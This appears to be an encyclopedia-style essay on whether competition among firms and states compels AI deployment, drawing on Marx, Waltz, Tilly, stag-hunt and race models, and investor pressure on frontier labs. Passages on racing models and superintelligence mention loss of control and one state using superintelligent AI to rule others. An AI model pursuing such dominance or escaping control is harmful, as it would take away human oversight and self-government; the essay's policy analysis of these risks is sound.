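# Are companies and states compelled to use AI for profit and power, whatever they intend?

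## What it means to say that AI deployment is compelled

Structural compulsion is the claim that a company's position in its market, or a state's position among its rivals, determines how it uses artificial intelligence (AI), whatever its leaders intend. On this view, replacing those leaders would not change how it uses AI.

Frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They publish charters, safety policies and pledges, and governments make similar declarations about weapons and surveillance. Deployment means selling an AI system, releasing it or using it internally. If structural pressures compel deployment whatever companies and states intend, an observer learns little about it from their stated goals and would do better to study competitors, investors and foreign rivals. If not, it matters a good deal who runs the companies and what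 they believe.

Philosophers call this a structural explanation. It describes a position and leaves out most of what is particular to the person who occupies it. Sally Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, takes an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. An instructor decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and a student named Mary gets the A. Mary wrote an excellent exam, but that does not explain why she got the A and another student, Bob, did not, because an excellent exam earns the A only if it is the best in the class, as Mary's was. Nothing about Mary explains why there was only one A, and if she had written a worse exam, someone else would have got it.

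The word "outcome" is also ambiguous in the classroom example. The curve fixes the number of As but not who earns them. Similarly, competition might ensure that some company sells a given AI product without determining which one. New leaders could then change what their own company does but leave the world much as it was, because a rival would sell the product instead. A company that turns down a contract is evidence against the claim that individual companies are compelled, but the industry as a whole may still be compelled if another company signs.

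A small experiment offers some evidence on whether competitors' positions or their personalities drive their choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Safe moved a player one step along the track. Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying. The race ran for at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict which of the 338 participants played Unsafe, but people chose it more often after their opponent had done so.

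That is roughly what a structural account would predict, but the evidence is weak. The analysis was exploratory and followed null results on both pre-registered hypotheses. The effect of race position, which the paper's title refers to, is also less certain than the effect of the opponent's move. Where both players had just chosen Safe, race position was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. Those choices also predicted later play, so some differences between individuals persisted. And since every pair raced under the same competitive rules, the experiment cannot show what people would have done without a race.

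### Three strengths of the claim

"Compelled" can mean at least three things, and they differ in how much it would take to refute them.

On the strongest reading, companies and states must use AI for profit and power because those that don't will not survive. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a version of this argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Responding to a well-known remark that technology merely opens a door, he said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". On his account, many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Karl Marx's account of competition between capitalists is similar. A single company that kept refusing a profitable use of AI and kept thriving would be a counterexample,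 although a defender of the claim could reply that the company will eventually have to adopt that use or fail.

On a weaker reading, an actor can deviate and survive, but it loses something by doing so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how this works in safety testing. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others cut theirs to keep up, and all of them end up testing less than they would like, in about the same relative positions as before. Yet any one of them could have kept testing and accepted a slower pace. How long it could do so depends on its slack, meaning the resources it can spend on aims other than survival and growth without going under or losing its leaders. Compulsion on this reading is a matter of degree, and the question is how much an actor would lose by deviating.

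Deviation may also be rare because the system selects and trains people who do not want to deviate. Nobody then feels any pressure. The chief executive releases the product because releasing it seems right, and someone who thought otherwise would never have raised the money or risen to the job. Haslanger's main example is similar. Lisa and Larry are equally talented, free of prejudice about gender roles, and unable to afford childcare in a community where women earn 75% of what men earn. Lisa quits her job rationally and because she wants what is best for her family, but Haslanger argues that the circumstances "canalized" her desires. Another woman in the same position, with a different upbringing and temperament, may well make the same choice. Extending this argument to companies assumes that investors and boards favour people who want to expand, and that years in the job strengthen that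 desire. This is plausible but needs its own evidence.

This last reading needs a slightly different counterfactual, in which the outcome stays the same under anyone who could realistically become chief executive and keep the job. A randomly chosen citizen in that job might run the company quite differently for a while. The reading is hard to test because a leader whose convictions happen to match what the market rewards looks the same from outside as one who got the job because of those convictions.

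### Which actors, and which ends

The claim can be true of one kind of actor and false of another. A frontier company needs very large sums for computing power and staff, so it depends on investors who expect a return. A firm that merely adopts AI, such as a bank or a haulage company, faces ordinary price competition. If a competitor uses AI to cut its costs and lower its prices, the firm must match those prices or lose customers. States seldom disappear as bankrupt firms do, so the idea that actors who resist the pressure are eliminated does not fit them well if taken literally. They risk losing security or influence instead, and they may face a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. States also write the rules under which companies compete, so a company may face real compulsion that a government could lift.

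Profit and power are also different goals. A government may pay for an AI weapon that will never earn anything, and a company may give up revenue to keep its influence over an industry standard. People conflate the two goals because each helps to secure the other, but evidence that firms must pursue profit does not show that states must pursue military advantage.

Compulsion does not imply harm either. A hospital that buys an AI scheduling system only because neighbouring hospitals did may still treat its patients sooner. Grey and Segerie point to the drug industry, where companies rarely race to the bottom on safety even though competition is fierce and time to market matters. Regulators demand extensive testing before a drug goes on sale, and failures bring lawsuits and ruin reputations. These structural pressures compel drug companies to test their products whatever their managers think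 of testing, and most people welcome the result. The claim that AI deployment is compelled concerns who or what determines how an actor uses AI, so one can accept it and still approve of the use.

### The collective-action problem

Much of the case for compulsion rests on the collective-action problem, in which the choice that is best for each actor leaves all of them worse off when everyone makes it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment in early 1950 where colleagues played a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences.

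Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the following payoff table to represent the view, which they reject, that major powers should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
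| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A gets more by racing either way, so it doesn't need to predict what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

The table supports structural compulsion only if the actors' positions determine its numbers. If the numbers represent profits, a leader who also cares about keeping a promise may still show restraint. If they represent everything the leader cares about, a change of leader can change the numbers. An argument from this game to compulsion therefore also needs the premise that the market or the rivalry between states overrides such differences between leaders. The three strengths of the claim are relevant again here.

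If the lone racer's payoff drops from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, each side does best by doing what the other does. Against a rival that restrains, restraint yields 3 and racing only 2.5. Against a rival that races, racing still yields 2 and restraint 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, but who go hungry if they wait for the stag without help. Mutual restraint is now stable, and mutual racing still is, because in either case neither side gains by switching alone.

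Whether A should hold back depends on how much it trusts B to do the same. If A assigns probability p to B's restraint, then with these numbers restraining is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better only when p is above 0.8, so A should race even if it is 70% confident that B will hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs also form a stag hunt, but with different numbers: 5 each if both sides hold back, 3 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. By the same calculation, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the other side will do so is more than only one third. They caution that little about their payoffs should be given weight beyond the ordering, so neither threshold describes the real world. Still, the gap between the thresholds suggests that calling AI competition a stag hunt leaves mostly open whether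 companies and states are compelled to race.

They first cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, on the ground that a race raises the risk of catastrophe. This alone does not change what each side should do, because racing still yields 4 rather than 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races. The advantage of racing alone over mutual restraint has to disappear too, so they also argue that the winner may not achieve dominance, since rivals can steal or sabotage its models, and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

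Companies and states may face a prisoner's dilemma over some decisions and a stag hunt over others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the game that states face depends chiefly on how harmful a loss of control over superintelligent AI would be, compared with the gain from winning safely. They assume that a state which races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Where states fear a rival's victory more than that risk, racing is the only stable outcome. They call this "Preemption" and find it most likely when the two sides are nearly level. When states expect a loss of control to be more harmful, they enter "Trust", where a mutual pause holds if each believes the other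 will keep to it. In a further case the leader pauses while the laggard races, so two states in one contest can be under different pressures.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) obtain a related result for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a standstill to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for the firms to race. When it is high, the only equilibrium is for them to pace, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

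In their model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, so each firm's profits grow at α − β when both race. If both instead pace themselves to keep level with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β). For tied firms at the safety boundary, pacing together is therefore worth at least as much as racing together only if the effective rate of disaster from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they would give up by pacing.

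At either extreme of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a change of leadership makes no difference, and at the high-risk extreme profit-seekers are compelled to show restraint. In the middle, two firms with identical incentives may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Leaders could matter a great deal there if rivals believe their promises or can check them. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

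### Compulsion, determinism and hypocrisy

Structural compulsion is often confused with technological determinism, but they are different theses. Middlebury College's *Technological Determinism* defines determinism by two ideas, that technology develops along a predictable path beyond cultural or political influence, and that it then organises society so as to further its own development. Someone who believes in structural compulsion can deny both, because they think the pressure to use a technology comes from rivals. If the competition disappeared, they would expect use of the technology to become optional, whereas a determinist would expect the same use as before. The two views can be hard to tell apart over a long stretch of history, because intense competition may push every society towards the same uses and make it look as though the technology had required them.

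Hypocrisy is simpler than compulsion because the speaker never held the stated goal. Grey and Segerie warn of "safety washing", in which a company advertises its safety commitments while skimping on testing. They also cite the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions. Ford discovered the defect, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept producing the car. Honest and conscientious leaders would fix a problem caused by hypocrisy or indifference, but under compulsion they would end up doing much the same as the people they replaced.

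Compulsion and hypocrisy can look the same from outside, because either can lead to a broken promise. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the company or state would have lost by keeping its promise. Both explanations can also be true at once. Grey and Segerie expect that competitive pressure might lead AI developers to release systems despite knowing their risks. A hypocrite also has reason to claim compulsion, since "somebody else would have done it" is a convenient excuse.

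Sincere belief in compulsion can also have effects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races because it is convinced its opponent will race gives the opponent a reason to start. In the stag hunt above, this belief is enough to leave two actors with 2 each, even though both prefer the outcome that gives them 3.

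## The case that capital compels companies

Karl Marx made the oldest detailed argument for structural compulsion, with cotton mills and potteries in mind. A non-Marxist could accept most of its steps, and financial journalists now make a similar argument about AI companies and their investors.

### Market dependence

The historian Robert Brenner, writing from the 1970s onwards about the origins of capitalism, argued that English tenant farmers kept raising output because of market dependence, meaning that they could live only by selling in competition with others. A peasant with enough land to feed a family could sell some grain when the price was good and otherwise ignore the market. A tenant, whose rent rose with what other farmers would bid for the land, had to sell the crop to keep the farm. If a neighbour found a cheaper way to grow wheat, the tenant had to match it or risk losing the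 lease. The tenant was therefore under a pressure to raise output that the peasant was not, even if the two were equally greedy.

A modern firm is in the tenant's position, since it buys its labour, materials and computing power with the money from its sales. Suppose every firm in a trade spends $90 to make a product and sells it for $100. One firm buys a machine that cuts its cost to $75, and lowers its price to $88. It now earns $13 on each sale instead of $10 and takes customers from the others, who would lose $2 on each sale if they matched the price. So they buy the machine too, and the price keeps falling, say to $83. Every firm then earns $8 on each sale, less than before anyone had the machine, but a firm that went back to the old method would lose $7 on each sale.

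A firm that pays out all its profits will fall behind, because it needs money to buy the next machine. Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that competition compels the capitalist "to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". He used "capital" to mean money that its owner spends in order to get more back. His reasoning does not depend on what the owner wants. Marx says that the capitalist and the miser both pile up wealth, but the miser does so from a quirk of character, whereas the capitalist is one wheel in a "social mechanism" and would have to do it whatever his character.

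Marx left the capitalist some choice. The owner decides how much of the surplus to reinvest and how much to spend, which Marx calls a "deliberate act". In one of his examples, a capitalist reinvests £2,400 of a £3,000 surplus and consumes the other £600. Marx also noticed that capitalists spent more freely as they grew richer, and suggested that a show of wealth helped them get credit. The £600 is a kind of slack, and we cannot work out from the argument alone how large it could become before a thriftier rival caught up.

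Some of Marx's best evidence came from manufacturers. In 1863, 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. The firms deplored the existing conditions but thought they could not prevent them by agreement among themselves. Marx concluded that the treatment of workers did not depend on the "good or ill will of the individual capitalist".

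Marx's other example is less clear. When the price of cotton rose, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. So competitors could agree on a limit, at least for a while. But the wealthier owners, who combined spinning with weaving, took advantage of the lower output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

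Employers have a motive to say that competition leaves them no choice, and a large firm may welcome a law that costs its smaller rivals more. But the potters asked for a law that would bind them too, so their petition is better evidence than a mere excuse would be.

Nobody in this story orders the potters to do anything. The philosopher Søren Mau tries to explain this kind of power without a commander in *‘The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations’* (2021), whose title phrase comes from Marx. He distinguishes economic power from violence, which works on people's bodies, and from ideology, which works on their beliefs. Economic power works on their surroundings, changing what they must do to get food, customers or materials, and they act accordingly. Mau thinks market prices carry "compulsory commands", whereas economists often describe them as carrying information.

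Mau borrows from Brenner a distinction between vertical relations, between owners and workers, and horizontal relations, among owners. A worker can leave one employer but must find another, and employers must keep up with each other. Executives' freedom depends mainly on the horizontal relations. In Mau's account, competition among owners itself rests on their power over workers, so the two groups are not fellow victims. An owner who refuses to compete also usually has more to fall back on than a worker who refuses a job. *Capital* can also support a milder reading. *Impersonal Domination in Marx’s Capital*, an article on Mau and the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich, describes capitalists' conduct as "strongly conditioned" by the market and discusses what responsibility they bear. If competition only conditions their conduct, they may still deserve some of the blame.

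### Firms that adopt AI

The example of the $90 product best fits firms that buy AI to cut labour costs. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several AI lawsuits, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that employers have strong incentives to cut staff and spend more on AI before their competitors do. He cites a technology company whose chief executive laid off 40% of the staff in early 2026 and attributed the decision to AI. The company's share price rose by nearly 25%.

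The Marxian argument depends a good deal on whether AI could already do the work of the people who left, though Butterick thinks this matters little. If AI has not yet lowered anyone's costs, no rival can use it to undercut the firm, and the pressure must come from what investors expect. A firm that dismisses people too early may also put itself at a competitive disadvantage to rivals that waited. A single jump in a share price does not show what would have happened to a similar company that kept its staff.

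An older machine shows how companies that don't adopt a technology can be forced out of the market. Butterick takes this example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 about a mechanical tomato harvester that the University of California, Davis, had developed. The machine was very productive and very expensive. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs were lost. In Winner's account, the growers who disappeared could not afford the harvester. Growers who could afford it but refused on principle would presumably have faced the same tomato prices.

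Adoption can also be hard to reverse. Marx distinguished between a capitalist who takes over an existing way of working and one who rebuilds it. Mau, following Marx, calls the rebuilding "real subsumption". Workers who lose their old skills and tools when their work is rebuilt cannot easily go back to the old way of working. Mau concludes that capital's power comes partly from the exercise of that power. By the same reasoning, a law firm that gives its junior lawyers a chatbot can cancel the subscription next year, but it will find this much harder if it has stopped hiring junior lawyers and reorganised its work around the software, even under a new managing partner who dislikes AI.

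Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff extended this argument to whole economies in their book *Inhuman Power* (2019). They suggest that AI could join transport and communications among what Marx called the general conditions of production, which firms of every kind rely on. A company would then need AI as much as it needs electricity. They also ask whether capital could keep accumulating if machines replaced all human workers. Whether the comparison with electricity holds depends on how useful AI turns out to be across different trades. Even if it holds, it would leave open which uses of AI a firm must accept, since not every firm that uses electricity runs a night shift.

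### Companies that build AI

A frontier company faces a different pressure from companies that buy AI to make other products more cheaply, because it spends heavily on a model before earning anything from it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), Scott Timcke, a social scientist at the University of Johannesburg, cites estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took several million dollars of computing power and that training its successor, GPT-4, took roughly $50–100 million. Industry projections put later training runs at $500 million to $1 billion each. A company can recover this money only by putting the finished model to use, so Timcke sees turning the spending into revenue as the main constraint on the whole sector.

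This gives a fairly direct reason why a company might deploy a model its leaders have doubts about. Once the company has spent $1 billion on training, holding the model back saves none of that money, and every month of delay gives rivals time to release something better. Timcke overstates the point by putting the cost of serving more users near zero, since each answer requires chips and electricity. But the reasoning holds as long as customers pay more than the answers cost to produce.

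Timcke argues more broadly that the AI boom is a response to a crisis in capitalism. Firms replace workers with machinery to outcompete their rivals. But in Marx's theory only labour produces surplus value, so the rate of profit tends to fall as machinery takes up a larger share of investment. Owners of capital then look for new places to invest. Timcke considers AI the latest of these, financed by credit and share sales while the companies make losses.

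One can accept that AI companies feel pressure to deploy without accepting the crisis thesis. The thesis depends on Marx's theory of value, which most economists reject, and Timcke acknowledges that the leading AI companies had published no audited accounts that could be used to check the claims about their spending. Timcke's figures also include a large success, Anthropic's annual recurring revenue of $47 billion by mid-2026. If AI proves very profitable, the crisis thesis will look weak, but companies could feel as much pressure as ever to keep up with each other.

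### The financing channel

Ordinary finance can also explain that pressure. Most frontier companies depend on outside investors. These investors can replace leaders who disappoint them, or they can refuse to fund the next model. So a leader who wants to keep the job, or keep the company at the frontier, will do what earns investors a return.

Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist, made this case in April 2026 in *AI companies are just companies*. He expects AI companies to maximise shareholders' returns up to the limits of the law, and writes that when their principles conflict with this, "profit will win every time". He accepts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincere about steering AI away from harm, but calls Amodei's words on the conflict between profit and safety "just noise". Armstrong predicts that Amodei or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would lose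 his job if he struck a balance between safety and competition that displeased investors.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round in March 2026, according to Armstrong, and the largest technology companies planned to invest more than $600 billion in AI during the year. Goldman Sachs put spending on AI over the next five years at more than $7 trillion, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, Axios, September 2026). If investors wanted even 10% a year on $7 trillion, AI would have to make $700 billion in annual profit, after the cost of replacing worn-out chips. Frontier companies would not have to earn all of that, because the money also pays for data centres and other equipment that earn revenue for their owners.

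Investors in these companies have also paid for growth that has yet to happen. Timcke puts Anthropic's valuation in mid-2026 at about $965 billion, roughly twenty times its annual recurring revenue. If its growth stopped and investors valued it at five times revenue, the company would be worth $235 billion, and its shareholders would have lost three quarters of their money even though it had lost no customers. So a leader who proposed to stop growing for a year would meet resistance even at a company that covers its costs. Mills makes a similar point about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then preparing to go public and needed steadily better models to justify their valuations.

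How far this amounts to compulsion depends on whether each premise holds. Investors' power to remove a chief executive depends on voting rights and company law, which differ between companies. Armstrong does not name an AI executive whom investors have removed for being too cautious, so that part of the column is a prediction. But without removing anyone, investors could leave a cautious company unable to pay for its next model by putting their money into a competitor.

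What investors demand also depends on what they think will earn a return. They would have reason to demand caution if an accident could wipe out their investment, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model even firms that care only about profit slow down when the risk of disaster is high enough. Armstrong's remedy, stronger liability for harm, relies on the same idea. It would put investors' own money at risk, so the pressure that now favours speed would favour safety more often. Armstrong is fatalistic about executives, but thinks citizens can change the law.

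Staff at these companies appear to feel the conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that employees keep discussing whether they should stop. Their doubts fit Armstrong's picture of sincere people who carry on regardless. But Kokotajlo also said that the people scaling AI "are doing something wrong", which makes sense only if they could do otherwise. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people could find a way to scale the models safely through willpower. That may be true of the technical problem, but it does not explain how a company would pay for a slower pace while its rivals kept going.

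### Elster's objection and Cohen's reply

Marxists have often explained a practice by saying that it serves capital. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to this in a 1982 article, *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory*. Marx had remarked that capitalism becomes more secure when able people without money can borrow and rise into the capitalist class. Elster replied that this benefit does not explain why such people rise. A practice can have useful effects by accident, so explaining it by those effects requires a mechanism by which they bring it about or keep it going.

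Office automation may well keep wages low by making workers afraid of losing their jobs, and employers in general may profit from this. But most of the benefit from one firm's automation would go to other employers, and no firm buys software to help them. The effect on wages therefore doesn't explain why companies automate, or give a reason to expect the next firm to do so, unless we can show how the general benefit influences each firm's decision.

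G. A. Cohen, who had defended explanations of this kind in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), replied that one can have good grounds for them before knowing the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, although nobody yet knew how a trait's usefulness led to its presence. Cohen thought a general pattern justified the belief, since animals tend to have a feature when it would be useful to them. Similarly, if firms in many industries and countries adopted a use of AI whenever it would raise their profits, that would be some evidence that they adopted it for this reason. Elster answered that such a pattern might have another cause. The firms' executives might, for example, have attended the same business schools and listened to the same consultants.

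The core of the Marxian argument does not need Cohen's defence, because Marx gives a mechanism. A firm that keeps its costs high loses customers to firms that don't, as the Staffordshire potters described. The financing channel also has a mechanism, since investors can withhold money. Elster's objection is stronger against claims about capital as a whole. Timcke writes of capital searching for new places to make a profit, but capital as a whole makes no decisions. To support the crisis thesis, Timcke would have to show that particular investors moved into AI because their returns elsewhere had fallen, since they may simply have thought that AI would make them rich.

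### Few companies, but many investors

A handful of companies make the most capable models, whereas the argument from falling prices assumes sellers who can barely cover their costs. With so few rivals, a company can charge well above cost and spend part of the difference on safety research or on keeping a promise that loses money. A bank or haulage firm that adopts AI may not have that margin. The objection therefore weakens the case that capital compels developers more than the case that it compels adopters. Research on how much competition constrains firms in other industries is relevant to the size of this effect.

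Marxists reply that competition does not depend only on the number of sellers in a market. Palermo (2017), in *Competition*, follows Marx in treating competition as an "external coercive law" that imposes the logic of capital on individuals and on society as a whole. On this view, large firms still compete for capital. In *Capital Vol. III Part V*, Marx argues that credit evens out rates of profit between industries, since lenders can move money to where it earns more. A company with no serious rival in AI would still have to offer investors about as much as they could get from an oil company or a drug maker at similar risk.

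This reply works better for a company that needs new money every year than for one that can pay for its models out of profits from search advertising or online shopping. If shareholders in the second kind of company sell, its share price falls, which makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares or buy other companies, but it can keep operating. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Microsoft, Amazon and Google have strong balance sheets, the cheapest capital and huge revenues from the same data centres in which they train their models. On that evidence, they should be freer from investor pressure than a developer that depends on each new funding round.

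The AI boom may be using up that slack. In June, Armstrong (2026) observed in *AI is revolutionising the stock market* that Big Tech "no longer prints money; it needs it". If so, the largest companies' choice to spend so much on AI has made them more dependent on investors. The Marxist would answer that they had no choice, because a company that spent less would have fallen behind. The Marxist may be right, but this answer assumes that companies are compelled to spend, which their need for capital was supposed to prove.

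Investors also differ in what they want. Fortune's commentary lists the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi among the possible winners from AI, because they combine cheap capital with abundant power supplies. A state that invests through such a fund may accept a lower return in exchange for influence or access to the technology. A company that depends on the fund's money would still be under pressure, but from a government's ambitions as well as from the market.

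## The case that rivalry compels states

A government that buys influence over AI through its wealth fund may itself be under pressure. That pressure would come from other states, which can attack, threaten or overtake it, rather than from competitors underselling it. Some political scientists think this danger makes very different governments behave alike.

### Anarchy and imitation

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known version of this view in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He began from anarchy, which in international relations means only that no authority stands above states. An invaded state has no police to call, as a robbed shopkeeper does, so it must provide for its own security. Waltz assumed little about what states want beyond survival.

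Waltz wanted to explain why governments with different beliefs and institutions so often act alike. He gave two causes, competition and socialisation. Through competition, a state that manages its army or technology badly loses ground to states that manage them well, so the others copy whichever state does best. Through socialisation, states that need trade, loans or allies learn to behave as other states expect. Lecture notes on the book from MIT OpenCourseWare say that, as a result, states are more alike in their conduct than in their cultures, regimes or histories.

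One of Waltz's examples is the early Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 preaching world revolution and scorning diplomacy. By 1922 they needed help from abroad, so they sent a delegation to an international conference in Genoa and signed a treaty with Germany. Lenin was still in charge and had not renounced the revolution, but his foreign policy had begun to resemble that of other countries.

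Waltz did not think that states always seek more power. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he describes power as a possibly useful means and warns that states run risks if they have too little or too much of it. A very strong state may frighten others into arming and joining forces against it. So on Waltz's theory, a state can hardly ignore a rival's military AI, but it need not seek world dominance through AI and has some reason not to.

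The theory also allows for mistakes, since Waltz accepts that states often behave foolishly and may suffer for it. John Mearsheimer, another realist, objects to this in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009). He argues that international outcomes depend largely on what the great powers do, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour is unlikely to predict the outcomes well. If Mearsheimer is right, Waltz has shown at most that states suffer for ignoring their rivals. This is the weaker reading of compulsion, in which an actor can deviate and survive.

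Waltz later argued that even nuclear weapons had not changed the "anarchic structure" states live in, only how states protect themselves. AI might change that structure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligent AI could rule over the others, which would replace anarchy with hierarchy. If governments believe this, the pressure on them is much greater than the ordinary pressure to keep an army up to date.

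### War, states and technology

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war produced the modern state. By his count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. To pay for soldiers and guns, rulers needed taxes, officials to collect them and courts to settle disputes among taxpayers. They also borrowed from merchants, which gave them a reason to protect trade. Rulers did all this to win wars, and hardly any of them set out to build a national state.

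This outcome did not depend on anyone intending it. War forced rulers to raise money, but Tilly also found that they did so in different ways and did not all end up with the same constitution. Some squeezed the money out of peasants through a large bureaucracy, while others bargained with rich cities.

Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about technology in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), ten years before the interview in which he said that competition "forces us through". He calls the mechanism military-economic adaptationism. People try out many technologies and ways of organising around them, and military and economic competition spreads the combinations that make a group richer or stronger.

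Dafoe thinks this holds only under some conditions, and the most important is the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one laboratory over ten years will find personalities, accidents and arguments. Someone who compares continents over several centuries will find that most societies ended up with the technologies that won wars and raised output, and both can be right. The mechanism also requires competition intense enough to hurt those who abstain, a technology that gives a real advantage, and enough time for that advantage to affect the outcome.

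On that account, competition is unlikely to determine AI policy over the next few years, because few people are making the decisions and the period is short. But AI might make competition take effect sooner. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect a century of technological progress in a decade if companies keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down. A government that declined to use AI might then fall behind within one leader's term of office.

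### The security dilemma

An arms race can begin even if neither side wants one, because each side's defences alarm the other. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When defence is easier and looks different from offence, a state can protect itself without alarming others.

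AI does badly on Jervis's second test because its defensive and offensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a neighbour's. The neighbour cannot know which use the owner intends. It may not even know how good the model is because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles.

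Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Rendall and colleagues discuss analysts who fear that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving a nuclear power unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome a defender's countermeasures. A false belief that AI could do so might still be dangerous, since a state that fears a disarming strike may shoot first in a crisis.

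A state might also attack to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt this. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason would also weaken the pressure to race, since a government that doubts AI will be decisive has much less reason to compete for it.

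### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) built a simple model of how much safety a competitor would give up to finish first. The "teams" in the model could be companies or states.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

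A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en). All the teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if μ is at least en.

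If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1 (complete safety). Weaker teams therefore take more risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again capped at 1, so its precautions depend on Δ, its lead over the runner-up.

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, having no information gives s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. With private information, the risk at this value of μ or higher is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ), which gives 4/12, or 33%. With public information, the risk when μ is at least e is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), which gives 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, or 42%. The table shows the same calculation with half as much enmity.

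| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

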